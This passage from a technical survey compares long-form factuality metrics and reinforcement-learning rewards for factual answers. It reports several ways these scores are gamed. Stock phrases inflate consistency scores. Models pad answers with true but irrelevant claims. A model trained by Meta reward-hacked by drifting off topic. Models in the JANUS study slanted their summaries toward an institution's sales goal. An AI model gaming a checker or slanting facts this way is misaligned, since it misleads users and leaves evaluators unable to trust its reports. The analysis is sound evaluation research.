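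Four of the six metrics, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, gave these phrases higher scores than real summaries. Replacing the whole summary with a phrase raised the score by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Ramprasad and Wallace added a phrase to the end of a summary instead, the score rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when a person corrected the summary's factual errors. In one example, chosen for its large effect, adding "The document discusses" after a claim that water has "structural memory" raised the score from 0.005 to 0.49.

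The phrases had little effect on GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contained false information, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases. It made the opposite error, preferring a false and unsupported summary, in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate.

SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model, as CORE does. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test CORE, but their results are a reason to check whether stock phrases can cause errors in its filter too.

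### True claims that add up to a false account

CORE removes claims that say too little, but an answer can also mislead with claims that are specific, distinct and true. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-2-13b-chat that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football, both named Dick Hanley. The biography therefore describes a person who never existed, but its FActScore was 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim.

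The corrected metric, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group's claims against that page alone. If the Hanley biography is matched with the swimmer's page, the death date counts as unsupported. If an answer clearly separates the two men, its claims form two groups and it isn't penalized.

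Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person and had models write biographies from retrieved passages. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reversed the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama copied more from the passages, which helped its FActScore, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators but overestimated their scores by up to 8 points. The method needs sources already sorted by person, as Wikipedia's pages are. It also catches only mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee point out that it would miss the false causal link in a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14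 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

Telling events in the wrong order can also imply false causes. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, 2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split them into events, and had GPT-4o-mini retell the events in the wrong order. In one case, a man was violent before his partner left him, but the altered version made his violence look like a reaction to her seeing someone else.

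One test measured how often a metric scored a correct summary above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time. The best existing method, in which GPT-4o-mini read the whole text at once, did so 64.23% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues proposed DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions and also checks the order of the events:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

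Here α is the share of claims that describe events, E and D are the factual precision of events and descriptions, and O is the share of event pairs in the right order. If all claims are true and three quarters of them describe events, but half the event pairs are out of order, the score is 0.75 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1, or 62.5%. DoveScore reached 65.25% on the test, far above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini when given the whole text.

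*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that such repairs are not enough, because adding event order or importance still leaves a flat list of facts with one extra property, which cannot represent how the parts of an answer fit together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the surveyed work that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split.

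Omitting important facts can also mislead. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between AI models, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can leave a false picture, even if many facts survive.

Recent models can slant an answer while keeping nearly all the facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, on 160 decisions such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model received three facts in favour and three against, and wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another for an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. With a goal, the models still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But they put favourable facts first more often, by about 11 percentage points on average, and all 12 shifted their wording toward the goal. For example,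 a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900", which a claim checker would still mark as supported.

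## Counting facts toward a target: F1@K

Factual precision favours short answers, since one correct claim is enough for 100%. Min and colleagues' paper does not correct for this, but the FActScore software includes a penalty. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the program lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 claims, unless the user changes that number. The penalty affects only very short answers, so Alpaca's biographies, at about 17 claims each, would usually avoid it.

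F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE, sets a target of K supported claims and lowers the score of any answer that has fewer.

### Why longer answers lose precision

Short answers have a second advantage because models become less accurate as they write more. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones. They suggested that models see the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, more often in training, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

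In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The texts covered 183 people and 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus. They checked each claim against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any claim that Wikipedia did not support. On 786 claims, this method agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE. Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other topics, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

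To find the cause, they tested whether early errors lead to later ones. They put a mistake in the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence. Accuracy also didn't fall just because more text came before. A 200-word section on a person's career was 92.5% accurate after 100 words about their early life and 92.3% accurate after about 400.

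The best explanation was what Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion". A model first uses its most reliable facts, then turns to less certain ones if it has to keep writing. When GPT-4o divided 400 words between two parts of a person's life, it was 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate than when it wrote all 400 about one part. In one example, a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gave February 2010 as the start of his service as a chief justice. The 200-word version wrongly gave the year of his appointment as 2009.

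These losses are small, and GPT-4o, the only model in the study, is now old. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, about 90% of the claims in the extra 400 words of the longest biographies were still accurate. A reader who wanted detail would be better off with those extra words, but the 100-word version scores highest on factual precision.

### The formula and the choice of K

As before, S is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. Then:

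- precision: P = S/T
- recall: R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so high precision cannot fully make up for low recall. Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Once it does, recall is 1 and the score is 2P/(P + 1). A model's overall score is its average over all questions.

True recall is the share of expected facts that an answer contains. F1@K has no list of expected facts, so it uses a target number of facts, K, instead. Any claim counts toward K if the evidence supports it, because the checker tests nothing else.

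K should represent how many supported facts a user would want. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice, researchers usually use the median or maximum number of claims in a sample of models' answers. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues collected answers from 16 models and used the median for each set of questions. This gave a K of 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 21 for ELI5, 11 for prompts that people had given ChatGPT, and 4 for FreshQA, a set of factual questions that mostly need short answers.

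Setting K to the median makes it depend on the models in the sample. If a new generation of models writes longer answers, K rises, and an answer that used to get full marks no longer does. Nearly half of the answers in the sample also have fewer than K claims, so they cannot score 1.0, however accurate they are. A 2026 retest of five factuality training methods measured how much scores change with K.

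### A padded answer and a relevance filter

Suppose K is 20. One answer addresses the question with 12 claims, of which 11 are supported. Another makes 20 true claims about something else. The table shows their scores under VeriScore's rules, which don't check relevance, and with a relevance filter like SAFE's, assuming the filter makes no mistakes.

| Answer | P | R | F1@20, no filter | F1@20, perfect filter |
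|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, 11 of 12 claims supported | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 true but unrelated claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| On-topic answer plus 9 unrelated claims | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Without a filter, the useless answer gets a perfect score and the useful one gets 0.69, but the filter reverses the ranking. VeriScore might not extract some of the unrelated claims, because its extraction step sees the question. One example in its instructions shows a remark about tomato plants in reply to a question about trees, and the model should extract nothing from it. But the instructions don't exclude clear factual claims just for being off topic.

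Song and colleagues dropped the filter because of its mistakes, the absence of off-topic answers, and its cost. With GPT-4, the fixed instructions for rewriting claims and judging their relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. The filter correctly removed only non-claims and tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", which a better extraction step would not have produced.

Other researchers came to similar conclusions. Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements and reasoned that current models follow instructions well, so they left the filter out of their method. Wan and colleagues had annotators review 400 answers from four models, and only 0.22% of the claims were irrelevant.

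This is good evidence that ordinary answers rarely contain unrelated claims, at least from models without a search engine. It is weak evidence about models trained with F1@K as the reward. Wrongly removing a relevant claim also changes the score less than counting unrelated claims can. In Song and colleagues' sample, the filter wrongly removed about 6% of all claims. If the on-topic answer above lost one of its 11 supported claims this way, its score would fall from 0.69 to 0.65, whereas 20 unrelated claims can score 1.0 without a filter.

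### What F1@K rewards

When an answer is below the target, adding a supported claim always raises the score. Adding a doubtful claim can also raise the expected score. If the claim's chance of being supported is p, the expected score becomes 2(S + p)/(T + K + 1), which is higher than before whenever p is more than half the current score. The on-topic answer scores 0.69, so a model would gain on average from adding any claim with more than about a 34% chance of being supported, even if the claim is more likely to be wrong than right.

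Once an answer has K supported claims, recall cannot rise. If all its claims are supported, adding more supported claims doesn't change the score. But an answer with errors can still benefit from supported filler, which raises precision. With K at 20, an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.89, and adding 25 more supported claims of any kind would raise this to 0.95.

A K that is too high for the question penalises a good short answer. If someone asks who wrote a certain novel, a one-sentence reply with a single correct claim scores 0.40 when K is 4 and 0.10 when K is 20. Even K = 4 can give the worse answer a higher score, since an answer with three correct claims and no errors scores 0.86, while one with six claims, including one error, scores 0.91.

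Song and colleagues saw this on FreshQA. GPT-4o gave short, direct answers that averaged 3.4 claims, with 74.7% of them supported. Claude 3 Haiku added background information and got a higher VeriScore, averaging 5.5 claims with 72.7% supported. Length also mattered on questions that called for longer answers. Across six sets of prompts, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and a later version averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the later version's shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16.

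"Long-form factuality in large language models" acknowledges that F1@K favours longer answers and that these are not always better. Forcing every model to write the same amount would make the comparison fairer, but people do not use models that way, and models that have to write more than necessary may make more mistakes.

### Why researchers still use it

F1@K's main advantage is that nobody has to write a reference answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to be more factual, uses it because defining every expected fact for an open question is "infeasible". Once the claims have been checked, F1@K takes little computation because it needs only S, T and K, but the checking can be expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 GPT-4o answers before they trained smaller models for the task.

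*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* also states that only a factual and sufficiently detailed answer can get a high F1@K. This is true if "detailed" means having many supported claims, but the 20 unrelated claims also meet that condition. F1@K is reasonable for comparing models if K suits the questions, the models' answers all address the question, and none of the models trained on the metric, but it is much riskier as a training reward.

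### FaStfact: a separate count for each answer

Wan and colleagues criticise F1@K for never penalising excess length and for taking K from automatically extracted claims, which are often faulty. They examined 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer and judged 39 problematic. Many were near-duplicates, including some from different sentences, so an answer can get closer to K just by repeating itself in an introduction and a summary.

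Their replacement, F1@K′, keeps the harmonic mean but changes recall to

R = 2/(1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

K′ is the number of claims that human annotators think should be extracted from that answer. Recall is 1 when S equals K′ and drops if S is higher or lower, and γ controls how quickly it drops. Suppose the automatic extractor finds 30 supported claims in an answer, but annotators count only 20 after removing duplicates. If γ is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, recall falls to 0.54.

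This penalises repetition, but other padding still works. K′ is based on the answer's content rather than what the question calls for, so each new filler claim raises K′ along with S. An answer with 20 true but trivial claims about the right subject scores 1.0. An answer with only one true claim also scores 1.0, because its K′ is 1, and this brings back the problem F1@K was supposed to solve. Completely unrelated claims don't raise the score, since FaStfact labels them irrelevant and leaves them out.

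Wan and colleagues tested how closely automatic methods matched the annotators on the 400 answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and a Qwen2.5 model. "Claim count error" is the average difference between a method's number of claims and the annotators' number.

| Method | Average F1@K′ | Claim count error | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.792 | – | – |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 3.4 | 5,615 |
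| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.3 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.3 | 49,622 |

FaStfact came closest and used the fewest tokens of these three methods, but its averages make it look more accurate than it was because its errors partly cancelled out. It scored biographies at 0.677, compared with the annotators' 0.522, and another set at 0.774, compared with their 0.889. The annotators also corrected FaStfact's own list of claims rather than starting from scratch, which probably brought their counts closer to FaStfact's. The test did not include deliberately padded answers, and each new answer needs its own human count.

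### Scoring only the vital information

Another approach is to decide what an answer should contain, as TREC's assessors did with their nuggets. Wanner and colleagues pair their precision score for vital claims with a recall score. A language model reads source documents for the question, lists the nuggets and labels each one "vital" or "okay". Then:

- vital precision = supported vital claims ÷ all vital claims in the answer
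- vital recall = vital nuggets found in the answer ÷ all vital nuggets on the list

Vital recall can detect a missing key fact, but vital precision cannot. The table shows results for questions with a single correct answer. The last two rows each give the share of answers with at least one error of a given kind.

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
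| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers without a vital nugget | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Vital recall fell less on open-ended questions, where it is harder to say which fact matters most. It dropped from 40.9% to 29.9% when the key fact was missing and to 37.9% when it was false.

The last two rows are less useful for judging a single answer, because about half of the original answers also failed. The lists may be too demanding. Questions with one correct answer had an average of 3.1 vital nuggets, so a correct answer could still miss some of them. GPT-4o also wrote and altered the answers, labelled the claims and did the grading, so the results may depend on what it counts as vital.

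Both formulas ignore claims that are not vital, so twenty unrelated claims would earn nothing, which is a clear improvement on F1@K. But adding those claims to a good answer would not lower its score. A model could raise vital recall by covering everything that might be on the list.

Naming several possible answers might also raise vital recall. In the false version of the Geronimo answer, GPT-4o changed "Apache" to "Sioux" but left a later mention of the Chiricahua Apache. A grader looking for "Apache" could still give the answer credit, which may partly explain why false answers had higher vital recall than answers without the key fact. Vital precision would count against the wrong names, so the two scores need to be read together.

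### Recall against retrieved facts

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, grade importance on a scale instead of using two labels. Their method retrieves documents for the question, and a language model extracts facts from them. After merging near-duplicates, a model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r), meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience (s), meaning how central it is to the topic. The importance of a fact is

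importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

The numbers α and β set how much each rating matters. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved documents support.

Suppose someone asks why a bridge collapsed, and the list contains the cause, the date and the bridge's length. With α and β both set to 1 and ratings invented for illustration, the scores would be:

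| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the collapse | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Date of the collapse | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Length of the bridge | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer that gives only the cause has a weighted recall of 2/3.25, or 62%. One that gives only the date and the length gets 38%. If every fact counted equally, the first would get 33% and the second 67%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 prompts from the LongForm dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest model averages, with every fact counting equally.

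| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| LongFact | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

Writing more brought little benefit. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was ten points lower. The models also covered the few most important facts better than the whole list.

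The very low scores raise doubts about the lists. GPT-4o-mini's precision on biographies was 13.3%, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the larger GPT-4o was over 90% accurate on biographies from the same dataset. The difference between the models is unlikely to explain the gap. The retrieved documents probably lacked many true facts the models gave, and such facts count as unsupported. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing, noisy or conflicting documents can distort recall.

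They did not test padded answers. Unrelated claims would add nothing to recall and usually lower precision, because the retrieved documents would not support them. Minor details from those documents are safer padding, since they count as supported and may also be on the list. For a biography, the documents come from Wikipedia, so a model could score well by reciting the person's article, whether or not the reader wanted that much detail. The extraction prompt also asks for new or unusual facts, which may leave out ordinary but necessary ones.

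A flawed list can reward mistakes. The judge that checks which facts an answer covers has instructions to assume that every listed fact is true. If a retrieved page gives the wrong birth year, an answer that repeats the error gains recall, and also precision because its claims are checked against the same page. An answer with the correct year could lose credit on both.

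## A model trained for factuality that drifted off topic: Meta, 2025

Jiang and colleagues had to show their models examples of filler before the models would write it, but Chen and colleagues saw a model start producing filler when given a reward meant to make it more factual. In an early experiment, they asked the model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer had high factual precision and many supported claims, but the reader learned only one thing about Wildes.

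The study first appeared in August 2025, and Chen and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

### How the training worked

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and in 2025 some of them got more facts wrong than similar models without such reasoning. Across six sets of factual questions, DeepSeek-R1's factual precision averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues suspected the cause was reinforcement learning on mathematics and code without enough attention to factuality, so they tried to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to check its facts as it reasoned.

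Another model, Llama 4, wrote about 7,000 training questions, such as "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?" Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made answers that scored above the average of the four more likely and the others less likely.

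The scores came mainly from VeriScore, which has no relevance filter. The original program took about two minutes to score an answer, too slow for training. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to less than five seconds.

They tested the trained model on six benchmarks: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, FactBench-Hard and Factory-Hard. They reported factual precision, detail level and a win rate for each. The win rate came from GPT-4o, which compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they call the base model.

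### A reward with three terms

The reward for an answer is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims (S in the earlier formulas) and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's and 0 if not. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. This avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also favours longer answers. One true claim earns 0.50, ten earn 0.91 and forty earn 0.98. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an independent retest of this method and four others, that the reward favours detail even when λ is 0.

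The second term rewards detail directly, with diminishing returns. Ten more supported claims raise the logarithm by 0.65 if the answer already has ten, but by only 0.22 if it has forty.

The third term covers relevance and general quality. During training, the base model acts as the judge by writing its own answer to the question and deciding whether that answer or the trained model's is better. It is instructed not to check facts or let length influence the decision, although LLM judges often favour longer answers anyway. Chen and colleagues chose this set-up because it directly tests whether training has made the answers worse than they were at the start. It also saved them from running a separate model. They did not try a stronger judge.

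### What each term changed

The table shows the results of training with different versions of the reward, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
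| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained with precision as the only reward made more supported claims than the base model and less than half as many unsupported ones, but GPT-4o usually preferred the base model's answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because some of the trained model's facts were less relevant to the question. They also warn that rewarding precision can teach a model to write very short answers. That did not happen in this run, perhaps because the extra 1 in the denominator penalises short answers.

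Adding the detail term produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. The researchers looked at the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

The relevance term raised the win rate by 10.9 points compared with precision alone, but it lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. Chen and colleagues present this version, which does not use the detail term, as their main result. Restoring that term with a small weight added about four supported claims and kept the win rate above 50%. With ten times that weight, the model made 88% more supported claims than the base model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

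An offline method had the same problem. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of answers collected before training, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. Chen and colleagues chose the pairs by factual precision and kept the two answers within about 10% of each other in length, so that the model would not just learn to write less. The DPO model reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model's 68.1%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. It made 25.7 supported claims per answer, more than the base model did, so short answers do not explain the low win rate.

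Chen and colleagues attribute the main model's better result to both their reward and online training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. The relevance term seems to have mattered more than online training. In the table, online training on precision alone had a win rate 5.7 points above DPO's, and adding the relevance term raised it by almost twice that amount.

### Why precision and detail rose as answers got worse

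Adding detail often lowers precision because of the "facts exhaustion" that Zhao and colleagues described. But a model runs out of reliable facts only if it stays on the subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may have very few reliable facts to state about Leon Wildes, but it can state many general facts about immigration law that a web search will easily confirm. Each of these facts increases F and usually increases F/(T + 1) too.

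The ablation results fit this explanation. Adding the detail term to the precision reward raised the average number of supported claims by 8.3 and unsupported claims by 0.4, so about 95% of the net increase was supported. When the reward also included the relevance term, the heavy detail weight added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so the supported share was 71%. This is probably because the model then had to find more of its extra material within the subject, where it made more mistakes.

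The main model's results on the separate benchmarks raise a related question.

| Benchmark | Precision, base → trained | Supported claims, base → trained | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
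| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |

Precision and detail improved most on Factory-Hard, where the win rate was also lowest. Its questions are difficult, and the base model made only about eight supported claims per answer. Reasoning may have helped the trained model recall more facts, but some of the additional claims could be general ones, as in the Wildes answer. A count of relevant claims would settle this, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

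Even a good answer from the main model contains padding. When asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the base model invented many details and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The main model left out these inventions, but it gave the address twice, and one of its "notable events" was that Bellevue, like many other hospitals, played an important part in the response to COVID-19.

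### What an off-topic answer could still earn

The following calculation uses two hypothetical answers as an illustration and is not a result from the study. The first answer is on topic, has 11 supported claims out of 12, and wins the comparison with the base model. The second makes 40 true claims about something else and loses. The table gives their rewards, calculated with natural logarithms, beside the win rates that Chen and colleagues measured at the same settings.

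| λ | μ | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 45.7% |

The off-topic answer gets a higher reward at every setting. At the setting used for the main model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1), the relevance term narrows the gap from 0.13 to 0.03. Yet the win rate recovered, so the model did not fully exploit the reward.

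One likely reason is that drifting slightly off topic can lower the reward. Adding nine true but unrelated claims to the on-topic answer would raise its first term by 0.06, from 0.85 to 0.91, which is less than the 0.1 it would lose if the judge changed its verdict. It would take 25 unrelated claims to make up for that loss. Reinforcement learning also depends on the answers the model happens to write, and four attempts at a question may rarely include one that is completely off topic, accurate and very long.

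Padding still raises the score if it doesn't change the judge's verdict. With nine unrelated claims, the answer would score 1.01 instead of 0.95 if the judge still preferred it.

A larger μ would help. At λ = 0, the first term is always below 1, so with μ at 1 or more, every winning answer would earn more than every losing one. But the model would then learn mainly to match the judge's preferences, including any biases. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which describes a method for training models to judge their own confidence, gives relevance a weight of this size. Its reward adds a yes-or-no relevance verdict to the share of claims that are verifiable and the share that match the model's reasoning, so relevance counts for up to a third of the total.

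### Safeguards and limits

Chen and colleagues used different models to score answers in training and in evaluation. During training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and checked the claims, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged relevance. For the final tests, they used the original VeriScore models and GPT-4o. If the trained model had only learned the quirks of the training checker or judge, its scores would probably have fallen in the final tests.

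Changing the underlying model does not guard against weaknesses that the two set-ups share. Both versions of VeriScore count a true but irrelevant claim as supported, so only the win rate can expose an off-topic answer.

A win rate of 54.4% means only that the answers were, on the whole, no worse than those of a small model from 2024. The win rate is also a poor check on facts. GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, to those of Qwen 2.5 32B on 68.0% of questions, although QwQ's factual precision was 13 points lower. Both the win rate and the claim scores are needed, because the difference between them revealed the problem.

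Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the results, citing the cost. They also acknowledge that the model may have adapted to what VeriScore in particular rewards.

### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a different team (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward that scores the whole answer instead of counting its claims. A language model compares the answer with passages from web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

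Filler cannot raise this reward, because an answer without errors already earns the maximum, and it may introduce an error. The opposite problem is that the reward favors shorter answers, which have fewer chances to be wrong. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with 20 claims would earn the reward 36% of the time and one with five claims 77% of the time.

The reward does not directly test relevance either, so the immigration law answer would earn 1 if all of it were true. The main protection is a penalty, common in reinforcement learning, for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. When this penalty was weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

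Training removed most of the model's errors with little loss of correct detail or helpfulness. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers to everyday requests, its length-adjusted win rate fell from 54.7% to 53.9%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 42.2%. They explain that a model can exploit VeriScore by adding correct but irrelevant information or by making high-level statements that are trivially true. In their example, the VeriScore-trained model gave the vaguer answer. This supports the Meta finding with a different model and different training questions. However, they don't mention a relevance term when describing this model, so it is closer to the precision-only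 row of the ablation and isn't a fair test of Meta's full reward.

Meta's researchers also tried giving credit for every claim that the evidence did not contradict, instead of only those it supported. The model made correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. The looser standard still rewarded drifting off topic because the reward was the share of claims that earned credit, and safe claims raised that share.

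### Rewarding the points an answer should cover

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a model that learned to avoid errors by saying little. Adding a reward for giving a more informative answer than the original model barely increased the number of claims. Adding a reward for making as many claims as the original model worked better, but there was a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy.

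Neither reward identifies which facts are missing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, uses a checklist for this. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, keeps those supported by Wikipedia, and removes duplicates and unimportant items. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the final checklist averaged 11 items per question.

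The method is called KLCF, and the main parts of its reward are:

- the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly, with a weight of 1/4
- among the items the answer addresses, the share it gets right, with a weight of 1/4
- the average score that a separate model gives the answer's claims for how likely they are to be true, with a weight of 1/2

There are also smaller terms for general quality and format, and a length penalty that starts at 850 tokens and grows to a full point at 2,048. In the 14-billion-parameter run, responses levelled off at around 700 tokens, so the penalty seldom applied.

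An off-topic answer does much worse under this reward than under Meta's. Forty true but unrelated claims would earn nothing for the first two parts and at most 0.5 for the third. An answer that covered half of the checklist without mistakes and averaged 0.9 for truth would earn 0.83. These figures are again only illustrative and leave out the smaller terms. Filler can still raise the average truth score of an answer that covers the checklist, but adding claims does not in itself increase the reward.

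The table compares KLCF with two simpler rewards. All three runs started from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with that model's. Recall is the recall component of F1@K, with K set to 64.

| Reward | Recall, LongFact | Precision, LongFact | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 76.0% | – | – |
| FActScore | 0.406 | 78.0% | 29.6% | 30.2% |
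| FActScore and number of claims | 0.652 | 75.7% | 70.3% | 61.5% |
| KLCF | 0.668 | 78.3% | 79.3% | 66.5% |

Rewarding the number of claims greatly raised the win rate in Baidu's work, whereas Meta's detail term lowered it. The win rates are not directly comparable, because Baidu's judge had to consider comprehensiveness as well as factuality. The starting model's answers may also have been too short, in which case more facts improved them. A reward for detail is therefore not always harmful, but a high claim count does not show whether the extra facts were useful.

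Baidu's ablation, which started from a model without instruction training, shows why the reward needs both the checklist and the truth score. With the truth score alone, precision was the highest of any version, but the win rate was only 36.8% on LongFact and 15.3% on Factory-Hard. With the checklist alone, the win rates were 95.0% and 81.5%, but precision fell below that of the untrained model on both benchmarks. The checklist contains only facts that the base model produced in its eight attempts, so a response gets no credit for including an essential fact that was missing from all eight.

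Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had stronger models write the checklists. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists into one rubric of required and optional points. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points. Optional points earn the remaining 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required point, so a model cannot make up for missing required points with optional ones.

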